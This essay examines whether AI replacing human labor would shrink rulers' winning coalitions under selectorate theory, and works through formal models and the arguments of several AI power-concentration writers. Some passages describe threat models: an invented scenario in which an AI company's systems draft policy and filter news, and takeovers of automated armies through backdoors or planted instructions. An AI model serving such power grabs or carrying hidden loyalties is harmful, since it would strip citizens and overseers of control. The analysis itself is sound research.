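Arguments about ordinary citizens, as opposed to soldiers and officials, usually start from money. The fullest version is *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025). They expect large companies to stop hiring junior staff as AI improves, then lay off existing staff from the bottom up until only the top executives remain. Drago and Laine think even the executives may go in some firms, but they describe this as the most speculative stage. The end point is labor-replacing AI, which does nearly all paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people.

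Drago and Laine argue that it is surprisingly hard to buy talent today because talented people are rare, hard to recognize and often attached to goals of their own. An AI that does research would have none of these drawbacks, and anyone who could afford the computers could have a copy. Rich people could therefore get results much more easily, while people who start with nothing would lose their main way of gaining power, which is useful work. Even in the best case, which Drago and Laine compare to a richer and more static Norway, those who owned capital when the change came would keep a permanent advantage.

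Their political argument concerns "powerful actors", meaning large organizations such as states, corporations and bureaucracies. These care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or threatening to revolt. The latter reason is close to selectorate theory, but they build most of their case on taxes and profits. A state that taxes its citizens gains from making them productive, so it tends to build schools and roads, maintain reliable courts and protect free speech.

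They apply the same reasoning to companies, arguing that Silicon Valley technology firms offer staff free meals and laundry because the firms compete fiercely for programmers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also apply their theory to companies, but they would explain a programmer's perks differently from a director's. A director gets rewards because he helps decide whether the chief executive keeps her job. Most programmers have no such influence and get their perks because they could work somewhere else.

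States that live on oil or minerals have less reason to invest in their people, and Drago and Laine argue that labor-replacing AI would put other states in the same position. Their revenue would come mostly from companies that build or use AI, and little from citizens. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the disputed claim that natural wealth leaves a country worse off. They write that the curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues begin to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia, where oil supplies about 30 percent and 75 percent of state revenue, respectively. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

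Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to run the industry, the army and the bureaucracy, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI could replace people in all these roles and would not run out. Norway escaped the resource curse through good government, and other countries can escape by building industries that need workers. Drago and Laine place less hope in the threat of revolt, partly because a government that buys off its people can return to repression later. AI would also help rulers spot threats early, and drones could defeat an armed uprising.

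Their own plan is to delay the moment when people lose their economic value and to prepare for it. They would develop AI that assists workers, spread its ownership widely and strengthen democratic institutions. They also want technical protection against disasters such as engineered pandemics, because they fear a disaster would lead governments to put AI under a few people's control.

Selectorate theory enters this argument only indirectly, through two passages that Drago and Laine quote from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who write about welfare in oil-rich states. Both passages cite a 2009 paper by "Mesquita and Smith", a reference that is easy to miss because it shortens Bueno de Mesquita's surname. The paper is probably the printed version of the article in which he and Smith added the threat of revolution to their model. Drago and Laine themselves never mention selectorate theory,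 *The Dictator's Handbook* or "The Rules for Rulers".

Eibl and Hertog contrast two schools of thought. Scholars in the rentier-state tradition, who study states that live mainly on income such as oil revenue, often expect rulers to pacify their people with generous welfare. Formal modelers, including Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, expect rulers to neglect the people and keep the money for a small elite. Drago and Laine take the term "rentier state" for their analogy, but their own prediction is closer to that of the formal modelers. They therefore share a prediction with selectorate theory, although they may not have taken it from there. Eibl and Hertog attribute it equally to Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, and Drago and Laine cite plenty of other research on resource-rich countries.

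The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours makes a shorter version of the argument in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of what it considers one of the world's most pressing problems. It says that democratic governments have a selfish reason to serve their citizens, as well as a duty, because happy and healthy people work more productively, pay more taxes and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies supplied most government revenue, the electorate would become "economically irrelevant" and that selfish reason would disappear.

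80,000 Hours responds to the objection that citizens would still have votes by arguing that technology might change so fast that an election every few years would have little influence, and that misinformation and lobbying could distort the result. Part of this reply is compatible with selectorate theory. If elections stopped deciding who holds office, the winning coalition would no longer be an electoral one. But lobbying and misinformation can also change what voters or politicians want without shrinking the coalition.

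The profile includes an invented scenario of how this might happen. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and the US government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives, with Apex holding three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI, the council produces economic models that predict collapse, and he backs down. By 2035 the company's executives get the decisions they want without seizing power, because their systems draft most proposals and filter the news. The basic model covers buying off a winning coalition or backing a challenger, but it does not cover power gained by controlling what everyone else knows.

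80,000 Hours also extends the argument about dictators' helpers to other large undertakings. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale today has to convince many people that it is good, or at least acceptable. An AI workforce would remove this check. But the organization is less certain than Drago and Laine about the outcome. It says competition could keep good AI widely available, and AI could make direct democracy easier. It also reports that AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but gave the same chance for all human occupations only by 2116.

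### "Keys to power" and "Humans need not apply"

Drago and Laine write that as AI replaces the need for humans, the "keys to power" might run entirely through land, capital, resources and control over AI. Viewers of Grey's video "The Rules for Rulers" will recognize the phrase, but it is weak evidence that Drago and Laine had the video in mind. Grey's keys are people or groups of people, whereas Drago and Laine's run through things that people own. Drago and Laine also write of "levers of power", and both expressions are ordinary English.

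The passage where they introduce the intelligence curse offers better evidence of a connection to Grey. They write, "Humans need not apply, and so humans will not get paid," and link the opening words to a YouTube video. "Humans Need Not Apply" is the title of Grey's earlier video about automation, so this is almost certainly a reference to him. It refers to his argument about jobs, however, not his argument about rulers. Someone who knows one video may well know the other, but the text doesn't show that either author did.

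Grey's two videos together contain most of the premises of the intelligence curse argument. In "Humans Need Not Apply" he argues that automation could leave many people unable to find work. A viewer who also accepts his account of why democracies invest in their citizens can easily conclude that democracies will stop investing in them once machines do the work.

Other similarities have different sources. Drago and Laine write that rentier states invest only enough to get the oil out of the ground, onto trucks and to the ports, which closely resembles Grey's point about gold mines. For further reading, they link to a chapter of a history called *Africa since 1940*. Their remark that powerful actors do not care about people out of goodness would fit well in *The Dictator's Handbook*, but when they discuss self-interest they mention Adam Smith, who said that we do not owe our dinner to the benevolence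 of the butcher, the brewer or the baker.

### Institutions that no longer need people

A similar conclusion can come from sources outside selectorate theory. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies step by step, without a sudden AI takeover. Their bibliography includes none of the academic work on selectorate theory, nor the popular book or Grey's video.

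Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why the economy, culture and the state serve human interests as well as they do. Part of their answer is that people deliberately steer these systems, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The rest is that the systems cannot work without human labor and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably capable and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

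The argument is simplest for the economy. For more than a century, about 60 percent of US GDP has gone to pay for labor, and consumer spending now makes up about 70 percent. Most people can buy coffee because they earn money by working. If AI did the work, then without a great deal of redistribution people would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. In the milder outcome, people would live comfortably but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and they would struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy was very rich.

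Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that badly harms its followers tends to die out with the communities that hold it, which has limited the damage ideas can do. AI systems could create and spread ideas without that limit.

On states, Kulveit and colleagues take from Charles Tilly the claim that governments became more responsive because they needed their citizens' labor, taxes and military service, and from Margaret Levi the point that tax collection depends on widespread voluntary compliance. They also cite Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani's book on Arab rentier states, which Eibl and Hertog cite in a passage that Drago and Laine quote. So the two best-developed arguments about AI and citizens both draw on research into rentier states, and neither cites selectorate theory directly.

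AI could weaken the state's dependence on people in several ways at once. A government that taxed AI profits would have less reason to invest in its citizens' education and skills. It would also need fewer police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. If AI systems also wrote and interpreted the law, the law might become too complicated for people to use without AI.

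Kulveit and colleagues come closest to selectorate theory when they discuss the security forces. They say that a government cannot treat its soldiers too badly, because they could remove it from office. In selectorate theory, a leader pays her coalition for much the same reason. They also note that a rentier state can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of important groups such as social elites and the military. But they do not ask the questions that a selectorate theorist would ask first: how large these groups are, how easily the ruler could replace their members, and what a rival could offer them.

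In selectorate theory, as in the coup scenarios, a ruler who needs fewer people becomes more powerful. Kulveit and colleagues think rulers could instead lose influence along with everyone else. Politicians might still officially make decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies would hand decisions to AI when their competitors did, and states would do the same when their rivals did.

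Redistribution would solve only part of the problem. If citizens lived on payments from the state, they would lose the influence that taxpayers have, and the state would gain economic power over them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, for example by counting the major business decisions AI systems make. They also propose looking for ways to limit the influence of AI, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

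### How the works are connected

These writers also read and use each other's work, which helps explain why they sound alike. Drago and Laine link to both *Gradual Disempowerment* and the coup report in their introduction and thank David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, for reviewing early drafts. An 80,000 Hours sentence explaining how secret loyalties could spread matches one of Forethought's captions word for word. The Effective Altruism Forum post describes a recent post by MacAskill as hinting at the same idea.

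AI writers can therefore repeat one another's claims about why rulers need people without checking the political science. The forum post attached the name of selectorate theory to a prediction much like ones other writers had already made on different grounds. A reader who finds fault with the theory has not yet answered those writers' arguments.

The table summarizes how each work is linked to selectorate theory and what it claims about AI.

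| Work | Type of link | Claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Direct citation, in a note on dictators' present need for supporters | A dictator with obedient AI could run the state and suppress uprisings with far fewer supporters |
| Effective Altruism Forum post | Direct use of the theory, as the source of a prediction | AI reduces the number of people a winning coalition needs, so politics will favor smaller groups |
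| Drago and Laine | Citation at second hand, through Eibl and Hertog; some shared vocabulary | States and firms that earn their money from AI lose their incentive to invest in people |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Similar conclusion, drawn from Tilly, Levi, and Beblawi and Luciani | Institutions stop serving people as they stop depending on human work and participation |
| Forethought | Similar argument about rulers' need for helpers | A small group, or one person, could seize and keep power with a loyal AI workforce |
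| 80,000 Hours | Similar argument about productive citizens | Automation removes governments' selfish reason to serve the electorate |

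## Whether replacing workers shrinks the winning coalition

Many of the AI arguments move from jobs to politics in one step: machines replace workers, so rulers depend on fewer people. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Rulers treat people well when they need them.
2. Rulers need people to work, to fight and to run the administration.
3. AI will do the work, the fighting and the administration.
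4. So rulers will need far fewer people, and the winning coalition (W) will shrink.

The meaning of "need" changes during the argument. In line 2, a ruler needs people for what they do, so a strike by dockworkers costs her money. In selectorate theory, she needs a member of her coalition because she could lose office if that person changed sides.

If "need" means needing people for their work throughout, the argument shows that the workforce will shrink, but nothing follows about W. Line 1 also becomes doubtful, because a ruler who depends on people's work may build them schools but may also stop them from leaving. *Building Blocks of Politics* points out that each emigrant is one fewer taxpayer. Rulers with small coalitions therefore tend to prevent emigration, as the Soviet Union and North Korea did. If "need" means needing people in order to hold office throughout, line 1 is roughly what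 selectorate theory claims, but line 2 is false of most workers.

The model that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith published in 2008 keeps the two kinds of need apart in its mathematics. The leader's budget is

F + t·N·y(x) ≥ p·x + W·g.

The left side is her income. F is free resources, such as oil money, N is the number of residents, t is the tax rate, and y(x) is what each resident produces, which rises with the amount of public goods, x. The right side is her spending on public goods, at price p, and on private goods worth g for each of the W coalition members. Workers count toward N, but they count toward W only if they belong to the coalition.

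Suppose 1,000 residents each produce 10 and pay 30 percent in tax. The leader collects 3,000 and has to keep 400 of them loyal. Then machines take over all the work, and their owners pay 3,000 in tax. The leader's revenue is the same, but it no longer comes from the residents' labor. She may well spend it differently, but she still has to keep 400 people loyal.

### Five cases

In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work. They are outside the selectorate (S) because neither skill nor service gives them a say in who rules. A prince who wants to replace the ruler gains nothing by winning over construction workers. If robots took over the building sites and the workers went home, the number of residents (N) would fall, but the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate would not change.

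The theory gives a weak reason to expect better public goods for those who remained. According to *Building Blocks of Politics*, immigrants without a vote make public goods more expensive and the coalition a smaller share of the population, so the leader provides less. With fewer such immigrants, the leader should provide more if revenue holds up.

Switzerland treats people with no say much better than the Gulf states do. Nearly a quarter of its residents are not citizens and so are outside S, yet many of them come from democracies where they could vote. *Building Blocks of Politics* suggests that they prefer Swiss public goods to a vote at home, and that Switzerland provides these goods because its winning coalition is large, though it excludes them. It admits that the size of the Swiss coalition is an intuition. Employers in Switzerland and the Gulf both rely on foreign labor, so a need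 for labor cannot explain the difference. The difference may be partly because well-off foreigners in Switzerland could easily live elsewhere.

South Africa under apartheid is a harder case. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) observe in *Our Argument* that the political elite is the rich in many societies, but in South Africa it was the whites. Black workers mined the gold and worked on white farms, while the law barred them from the elections that chose the government. The selectorate was roughly the white electorate, and the winning coalition was the part of it that kept the National Party in office. Replacing black miners with machines would have changed neither group.

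But Black workers could also strike, and the strikes of the 1970s and 1980s were among the pressures that ended white rule. Although these workers had no say within the system, their labor gave them some power over whether it lasted. Automation would have weakened that power. It would not have shrunk W in 1975, but it might have delayed W's later growth.

Automation leaves the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S) unchanged, because the right to vote doesn't depend on having a job. Pensioners vote without working, and rival parties compete for their support. If governments cared for people in proportion to what they produce, the retired would be the first to lose out, and in most rich democracies they clearly aren't. Pensioners did pay taxes when they were younger, and other people's wages now pay for their pensions. That may explain why the public thinks they deserve a pension and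 how the state can afford it, but it doesn't affect who can vote a government out.

If machines did all the paid work and elections still decided who governs, everyone would be in the pensioners' position. S would still be the electorate, and W would still be the number of voters it takes to win. The owners of the machines might have great influence over what voters believe and what politicians promise, but a politician who lost the vote would still lose office. Much depends on elections continuing to work, and they can fail even without AI. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that many elected leaders have turned their countries into dictatorships.

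The last case is a one-party state in which a committee of 25 chooses the leader by majority vote, so 13 members are enough. The country replaces its million soldiers with machines that obey whichever leader the committee chooses. The soldiers had no vote on the committee, so W is still 13. S depends on who had a chance of joining the committee. If officers used to reach it by rising through the army, they no longer can, and S shrinks. A general who sits on the committee because he commanded troops keeps his vote at first, but he may lose it because he no longer commands any.

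This changes if the machines obey the leader personally. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe how Saddam Hussein, six days after becoming president of Iraq in July 1979, called the government's leading figures to the ruling Baath party's headquarters. He announced that he had discovered a plot, which he had almost certainly invented, and read out the names of 68 supposed members one at a time. Armed guards removed those who were reluctant to leave. Executioners later killed 22 of the 68, while the people who had kept their seats cheered. Formally, the people in that room could have replaced him, but in practice they could not because the guards obeyed him.

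### Soldiers, police and officials

According to *Building Blocks of Politics*, a ruler with a small coalition has to bring the military into the selectorate, because soldiers with no stake in the system would overthrow it. She can either train only people who are already in the selectorate or admit people once they have learned to fight. A government with a large coalition has less to fear from revolution and can recruit soldiers from outside the selectorate. So an officer under a dictator has a say because he can fight, and if machines do the fighting, the ruler no longer has that reason to give him one.

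Replacing human enforcers with drones would also remove a conflict of interest. The ruler's supporters benefit from a credible challenger, since without one she has no reason to reward them. They are therefore half-hearted about punishing rivals from their own ranks, and she may have to hire ambitious outsiders from the selectorate to do it.

The theory's definition of the winning coalition, W, leaves some room for the argument that replacing workers shrinks it. *The Logic of Political Survival*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow, describes a coalition as large enough when its support gives the leadership power over the rest of the selectorate and everyone outside it. How many people this takes depends partly on whether the qualities that count are widely distributed or "lumpy". Votes are widely distributed, but command of troops is lumpy because one general may control thousands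 of soldiers.

Suppose a dictator's coalition has 100 members, of whom 60 are officers who each control a garrison and 40 are civilians. A challenger needs all 100 places filled to hold the country. The dictator then replaces the garrisons with machines that any future ruler could control through five technicians. A challenger now needs those five and the 40 civilians, so W falls from 100 to 45. But if a separate officer still controlled the machines in each garrison, W would remain at 100, even though every ordinary soldier had lost his job. In this example W shrinks because fewer people control the force, which replacing soldiers makes possible but doesn't guarantee.

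The dictator now also has to satisfy the five technicians. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways somebody might take over an automated army, including a cyberattack by a foreign enemy, a hidden backdoor and instructions planted by an insider. The threat could come from staff at the company that built the army or from politicians already in office. The dictator may therefore have to pay the technicians very well, even after dismissing her colonels.

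Elections depend on enforcement too, because voters cannot physically remove a president who loses and refuses to leave. *Building Blocks of Politics* similarly argues that term limits work only if the coalition is willing to remove the leader when her time is up. Members of a small coalition have too much to lose by trying to remove the leader, so some dictatorships have term limits that nobody enforces.

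In a large democracy, removing a defeated president depends on officials who certify the result and soldiers who ignore the loser's orders. Selectorate theory counts these people as ordinary voters, if it counts them at all. A defeated president with an obedient army of machines could stay in office without their cooperation. Leaders of large coalitions also struggle to recruit people to repress their fellow citizens, because the private rewards are too small. Machines would remove that obstacle too. The winning coalition could then shrink from millions of voters to a handful of people, even though everyone kept the right to vote.

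This is the best version of the argument, but it covers far fewer jobs than the four-line version. Replacing accountants, truck drivers and programmers does not directly help a defeated president stay in office. Even an automated army helps her only if it obeys her and not the courts, which depends on how people design it and who oversees it.

### Where W and S come from

To conclude that W will shrink, this version must also assume that the size of W depends on who can enforce a claim to office, and that institutions change when the people who can do so change. The basic model cannot supply this assumption, because institutions fix W and S before the game begins. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues have since partly supplied it.

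In the 2008 model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add a revolutionary who asks residents to overthrow the whole system. Roughly, residents rebel if their chance of success, multiplied by what they would gain, is greater than what they would lose by trying. Public goods make people more content, but some, such as freedom of assembly, also help them organize.

In the authors' numerical example, which covers coalitions of up to 1,000 people, a revolt threatens the leader only when the winning coalition has between 39 and 662 members. People are unhappy but unable to organize when the coalition is smaller, and able to organize but fairly satisfied when it is larger. Within that range, the leader does better to cut public goods if the coalition has up to 494 members, so that people cannot organize, and to provide more if it is larger, so that they don't want to revolt.

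Cutting public goods also makes it easier for the leader to shrink the coalition. Coalition members usually oppose a purge because each might be a victim, and a victim loses much more than a survivor gains, so a leader who plans one has to hide her intentions, as Hussein did. After she cuts public goods, her supporters are worse off and would gain more from belonging to a smaller coalition, so they resist a purge less. People outside the coalition have no reason to resist because they receive the same meager public goods whether or not the purge happens.

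Free resources, meaning government income that requires little work from citizens, strengthen this effect in small coalitions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that, under revolutionary pressure, governments with such income were more likely to become more authoritarian, while those without it tended to democratize. This finding is the closest selectorate theory comes to the missing premise. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have much in common with one funded by oil.

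But in this model, free resources lead to a smaller coalition only when there is a threat of revolt. One of the 2008 hypotheses is that without a credible threat, free resources make no difference to how democratic a country becomes. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and drones to make revolt nearly hopeless. If they are right, the chance of a successful revolt in the model drops to almost zero, nobody rebels, and the conditions that made the leader's supporters more willing to accept a purge disappear. She would still like a smaller coalition, and they would still oppose one. Anyone who uses the 2008 results to argue that AI income will shrink W therefore cannot also assume that AI has ended the danger of revolt.

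The model also has no guards, so supporters who suspect a purge can always stop it by joining the challenger, but in Baghdad they could not. The model therefore cannot be used to determine whether a ruler with machines could purge her supporters against their wishes, which is the central question for the AI argument.

The model's treatment of civil war comes a little closer. As *Building Blocks of Politics* explains it, the selectorate fights the disenfranchised, and a multiplier represents the selectorate's greater military skill. New technology could change the multiplier, but the model does not cover how. A very large multiplier could reasonably represent an automated army. It would help explain why the disenfranchised could no longer force their way in, but not why the leader's own supporters would lose their places in the winning coalition.

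*Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2017) later added more threats, combining coups, mass movements, and shocks to the leader's health, the economy and government revenue in one model. Leaders can respond with purges, democratization, more public goods or more private rewards, so the size of the coalition is no longer fixed in advance. However, the changes the paper studies begin with a threat to the leader or a downturn. An AI boom would instead benefit any government able to tax it, and the paper does not list a fall in the need for labor among its shocks.

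In selectorate theory, a victorious revolutionary would prefer a small coalition, like any other leader, so a larger coalition after a revolution implies that something limited his choice. *Building Blocks of Politics* gives two examples. Nelson Mandela's movement did not win outright and had to reach an agreement with the old government. In America, thirteen colonies won together, and no single leader could write the rules. On this account, W grew because several groups were strong enough to insist on it. An advocate of the AI argument could reasonably extend the theory to say that W may shrink again if those groups lose their strength.

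Other theories of the state supply the missing premise more directly. In them, rulers conceded the vote to people whose taxes or military service they needed. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich, under threat of revolution, give the poor a say because the poor would not believe a mere promise to share wealth. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that this account doesn't allow for a ruler who buys off some of the poor and ignores the rest. A writer arguing that automation will undo democracy would probably do better with one of these theories than with the selectorate model.

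*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an assessment of selectorate theory for studying authoritarian politics, casts doubt on whether S and W are useful concepts where a country has no formal rules for choosing the next leader, or has rules that make no difference. Many of the AI scenarios are about dictators in such countries. If nobody can say who belongs to W today, it is hard to check a prediction that W will shrink.

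### MacAskill and Moorhouse's note

MacAskill and Moorhouse limit their passage on dictators to armies, police forces and bureaucracies, where the workers overlap with the people whose political support the ruler needs. They therefore avoid the cruder argument that replacing workers of any kind shrinks the winning coalition.

Obedient AI could do the coalition's work almost by definition. But it removes the danger of overthrow only if nobody else can change whom the AI obeys. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume this when they suppose that the AI follows the dictator's commands, yet their next item, on military coups, is about people who might take control of such systems. Together, the two passages suggest that the coalition would change and probably shrink, but not that it would disappear.

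Their claim that a dictator would no longer need a coalition is therefore less accurate than their later remark that leaders with automated armies and bureaucracies could rely on a *much smaller* one. The later remark is plausible if a few people control the machines. Their citation of *The Logic of Political Survival* does not support it, though the book does explain what a leader with a small coalition would do.

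### Votes and economic output

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, separates two reasons for looking after people, the money they supply and their influence over who governs. The four-line argument blurs this distinction. A pensioner who votes supplies only influence, and a migrant worker in the Gulf supplies only money. Few other writers on AI separate the two so clearly.

Drago and Laine soon bring votes and economic output together again, writing that citizens get their bargaining power from both. In discussing states that depend on oil, they say that people without money struggle to make demands. In their account of an economy run by AI, most people lack the economic power to make any demands at all. By this point they no longer consider votes, although they have given no reason why people who lose their jobs would also lose their influence over who governs.

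Drago and Laine accept that parents might still want human teachers, but argue that nobody would have an incentive to fund the schools, because education would no longer produce taxable workers. But in a democracy parents vote, so a politician who closes the schools gives her rival an easy issue to campaign on, even if the pupils will never pay tax. Drago and Laine need to explain why politicians would no longer have this incentive to fund schools.

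They do give one reason why a government might disappoint its voters. If a state taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income, it could fall behind states that did not. That risk might limit what a leader can offer, but her rival would face the same limit, and the leader would still need the same number of voters. A more promising reply is that people with no income have less money for campaigns, lawyers and newspapers, while the owners of AI have much more. That could well change which promises politicians make. Selectorate theory is a poor guide to how much they would change, because it treats all supporters as equally important.

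The remaining possibility is that democracy itself breaks down. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Drago and Laine's main example is Norway, which had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest bureaucracy and an active press, and now has an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. This fits selectorate theory quite well, since Norway had a large winning coalition before it found oil and kept it afterward.

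Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row. Norway is also an incomplete test of their fear, because about 70 percent of its government revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and its soldiers, police officers and civil servants are people who can refuse an order.

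## Whether fewer supporters make a ruler safer

AI could reduce the number of people a ruler has to keep loyal, for example if a few technicians replace dozens of garrison commanders. This wouldn't necessarily make the ruler safer, or lead rulers to keep cutting their coalitions for as long as AI lets them, although readers could draw both conclusions from Grey's third rule and the historical record. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democrats on average. But the typical autocrat in their theory has a large selectorate (S) as well as a small winning coalition (W), so we can't tell from this comparison whether the large S or the small W protects him.

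In selectorate theory, a ruler's safety depends mainly on W/S, the ratio of the winning coalition's size to the selectorate's. A simplified version of the model shows how much a high ratio costs a ruler.

### The price of loyalty

Leave out public goods and personal liking, and suppose that supporters value money in proportion to its amount. In each round the ruler has revenue R and pays each of her W supporters an amount z. Supporters care less about later rounds than about the present one. The weight they put on the next round is δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, so a payment two rounds away counts for δ² of its value. For a supporter who stays loyal, the payments are worth

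z + δz + δ²z + … = z/(1 − δ).

A rival also needs W supporters. He can promise them the whole budget, or R/W each, but only in the round when he takes over. He then chooses a permanent coalition from the selectorate and pays its members z, because he now has the same problem as the ruler he replaced. A defector has a W/S chance of being among them, so defecting is worth

R/W + (W/S) × δz/(1 − δ).

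The ruler keeps her supporters if staying is worth at least as much as defecting. Setting the two equal gives the least she can pay each of them:

z = (R/W) × (1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S).

She pays this to W people, so the share of the budget she must spend is

(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S).

This is a special case of the loyalty condition in the 2008 model by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith. The next table gives the results for a revenue of 1,000 and δ = 0.9.

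| Coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Defector's chance of a later place | Pay per supporter | Share of budget spent | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 1.01 | 10.1% | 899 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 10.1 | 10.1% | 899 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 18.2 | 18.2% | 818 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 100 | 100% | 0 |

A ruler who cuts her coalition from 100 to 10 saves nothing if the selectorate shrinks in proportion, because each supporter gets ten times as much. If the coalition stays at 10 while the selectorate falls from 1,000 to 20, the share she must pay out rises from 10.1 percent to 18.2 percent. If the selectorate falls to 10, every supporter is certain of a place under the rival, so she has to match the rival's offer in full.

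In the model, the ruler keeps office in all four cases as long as she pays her supporters. The money in the last column matters to her safety because it is what she has left for an emergency. By that measure, she is least safe with 10 supporters and nobody to replace them.

The result also depends on δ. If supporters put only half as much weight on the next round as on this one, the ruler with a selectorate of 1,000 has to spend 50.3 percent of the budget. Supporters also become less loyal if they doubt that she will be there to pay them. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022) gives the example of Robert Mugabe, who wrecked Zimbabwe's economy but kept the loyalty of the army and the elite for most of his 37 years in power. They turned on him when his health was failing and they feared that his wife would succeed him.

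### When public goods count too

The simplified formula exaggerates the importance of the ratio. It assumes that supporters receive only private goods, so those left out by a rival lose everything, whatever the size of the coalition. In the full model they would still receive public goods, which matter most when the coalition is large.

The earlier worked example, in which a unit of the public good costs p = 100 and supporters value rewards at √g + √x, can show how much difference this makes. With those functions, the loyalty condition in the 2002 article by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives the ruler's share of spending as

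[(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δ(1 − W/S) × p/(W + p))]².

The new term, p/(W + p), is the share of a supporter's benefits that comes from private goods. It is 91 percent when W is 10 and 50 percent when W is 100.

The ruler in the earlier example cuts her coalition from 100 to 10 while the selectorate shrinks from 10,000 to 50. Under the simplified formula, her spending rises from 10.1 percent of the budget to 12.2 percent, so she is less safe. When the model includes public goods, her spending falls from 3.4 percent to 1.8 percent, so she is safer. These shares are lower because the square roots make one huge payment less attractive than a steady income. But if the selectorate shrinks to 20 instead of 50, her spending rises to 3.9 percent, and she is slightly less safe than she was with 100 supporters.

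So a smaller coalition by itself helps a ruler, and Grey's rule is often good advice. The rule fails when the pool of possible replacements shrinks much faster than the coalition.

The evidence on coups and revolutions also casts doubt on the idea that fewer supporters always make a ruler safer. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated the risk of each from a country's institutions, economy, protests and the health and tenure of its leader. Both risks are highest at intermediate coalition sizes. A leader who starts with a very large coalition and cuts it therefore faces rising risk before she reaches the relative safety of a very small one. These estimates are averages across many countries, and they don't show what would happen to a ruler who could make the whole cut at once.

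### A few insiders whom nobody can replace

An AI-dependent state could easily end up with a small selectorate. Suppose a ruler's power rests on ten people who control the most capable models, the data centers and the chip supply. Nobody else has the access or knowledge to replace them, so the ten make up both the selectorate and the coalition. Each of the ten knows that any new ruler would need him too. This makes the ruler much weaker than a dictator who relies on ten generals but could replace them with any of a thousand colonels.

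AI might instead make insiders easier to replace. If running a data center required no special skill because AI did the difficult parts, the ruler could give the job to almost anybody she trusted. She would then have ten supporters and a large pool of substitutes, which is the best position for her. Whether she gains from automation therefore depends on how hard her remaining supporters are to replace, which can't be determined by counting the jobs AI has taken over.

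It also depends on how a ruler can lose office. The 100 percent figure assumes that any one of the ten can bring her down by joining a rival, as in the 2008 model. In the 2002 model, a rival needs W supporters of his own, here all ten, so the ruler can stop him by keeping just one person loyal. This costs her about 1.1 percent of the budget if supporters receive only private goods. The higher cost applies if any insider can shut down the machines on his own, but if the machines keep working for her unless all ten agree to transfer control, she can ignore nine of them.

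So far, the insiders' jobs have needed people. In the theory, a ruler who drops a supporter replaces him with another member of the selectorate, who also wants to be paid and could also defect. If AI can do an insider's job without him, the formula no longer applies, because a machine isn't a member of the selectorate and has no use for a rival's money.

Subtracting one from W repairs the formula if the machine would serve any ruler, because the incumbent and the rival then both need nine people instead of ten. But if the machine obeys only the incumbent, she needs nine people and the rival still needs ten. The formula uses the same W for both of them, so it can't represent her advantage, or a rival who secretly gains control of the machine and reverses it. Selectorate theory can explain a good deal about how a ruler treats the nine people who remain, but not who controls the machine.

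### What each group wants

A ruler who would be safer with a smaller coalition may not be able to get one, because other people usually want something else. The next table shows the preferences about the sizes of W and S that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues work out for the ordinary case, where W is at most about half of S.

| Group | Preferred W | Preferred S | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Small | Large | She can spend less on her supporters and keep more |
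| Winning coalition | Very small or large, if they keep their places | Small | They want large private rewards, or a leader who has to work hard for them |
| Rest of the selectorate | Large | Small | They receive only public goods |
| Disenfranchised | Large | Small | They receive only public goods |

In the model, only the leader wants a larger selectorate (S). Even the disenfranchised gain nothing from getting the vote if W, the number of votes a leader needs to win, stays the same. A larger S makes the leader's supporters more loyal, so she can spend less on everything, including public goods. The new voters get a small chance of joining a future coalition, but that chance is worth nothing to them because the leader never loses power in the basic model. Outsiders benefit when W increases.

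In the 2008 model's numerical example, coalition members start to gain from expansion once the coalition has 377 members. Below that size, they and the leader could in principle agree on a smaller coalition, but agreement is difficult because some members would have to be removed.

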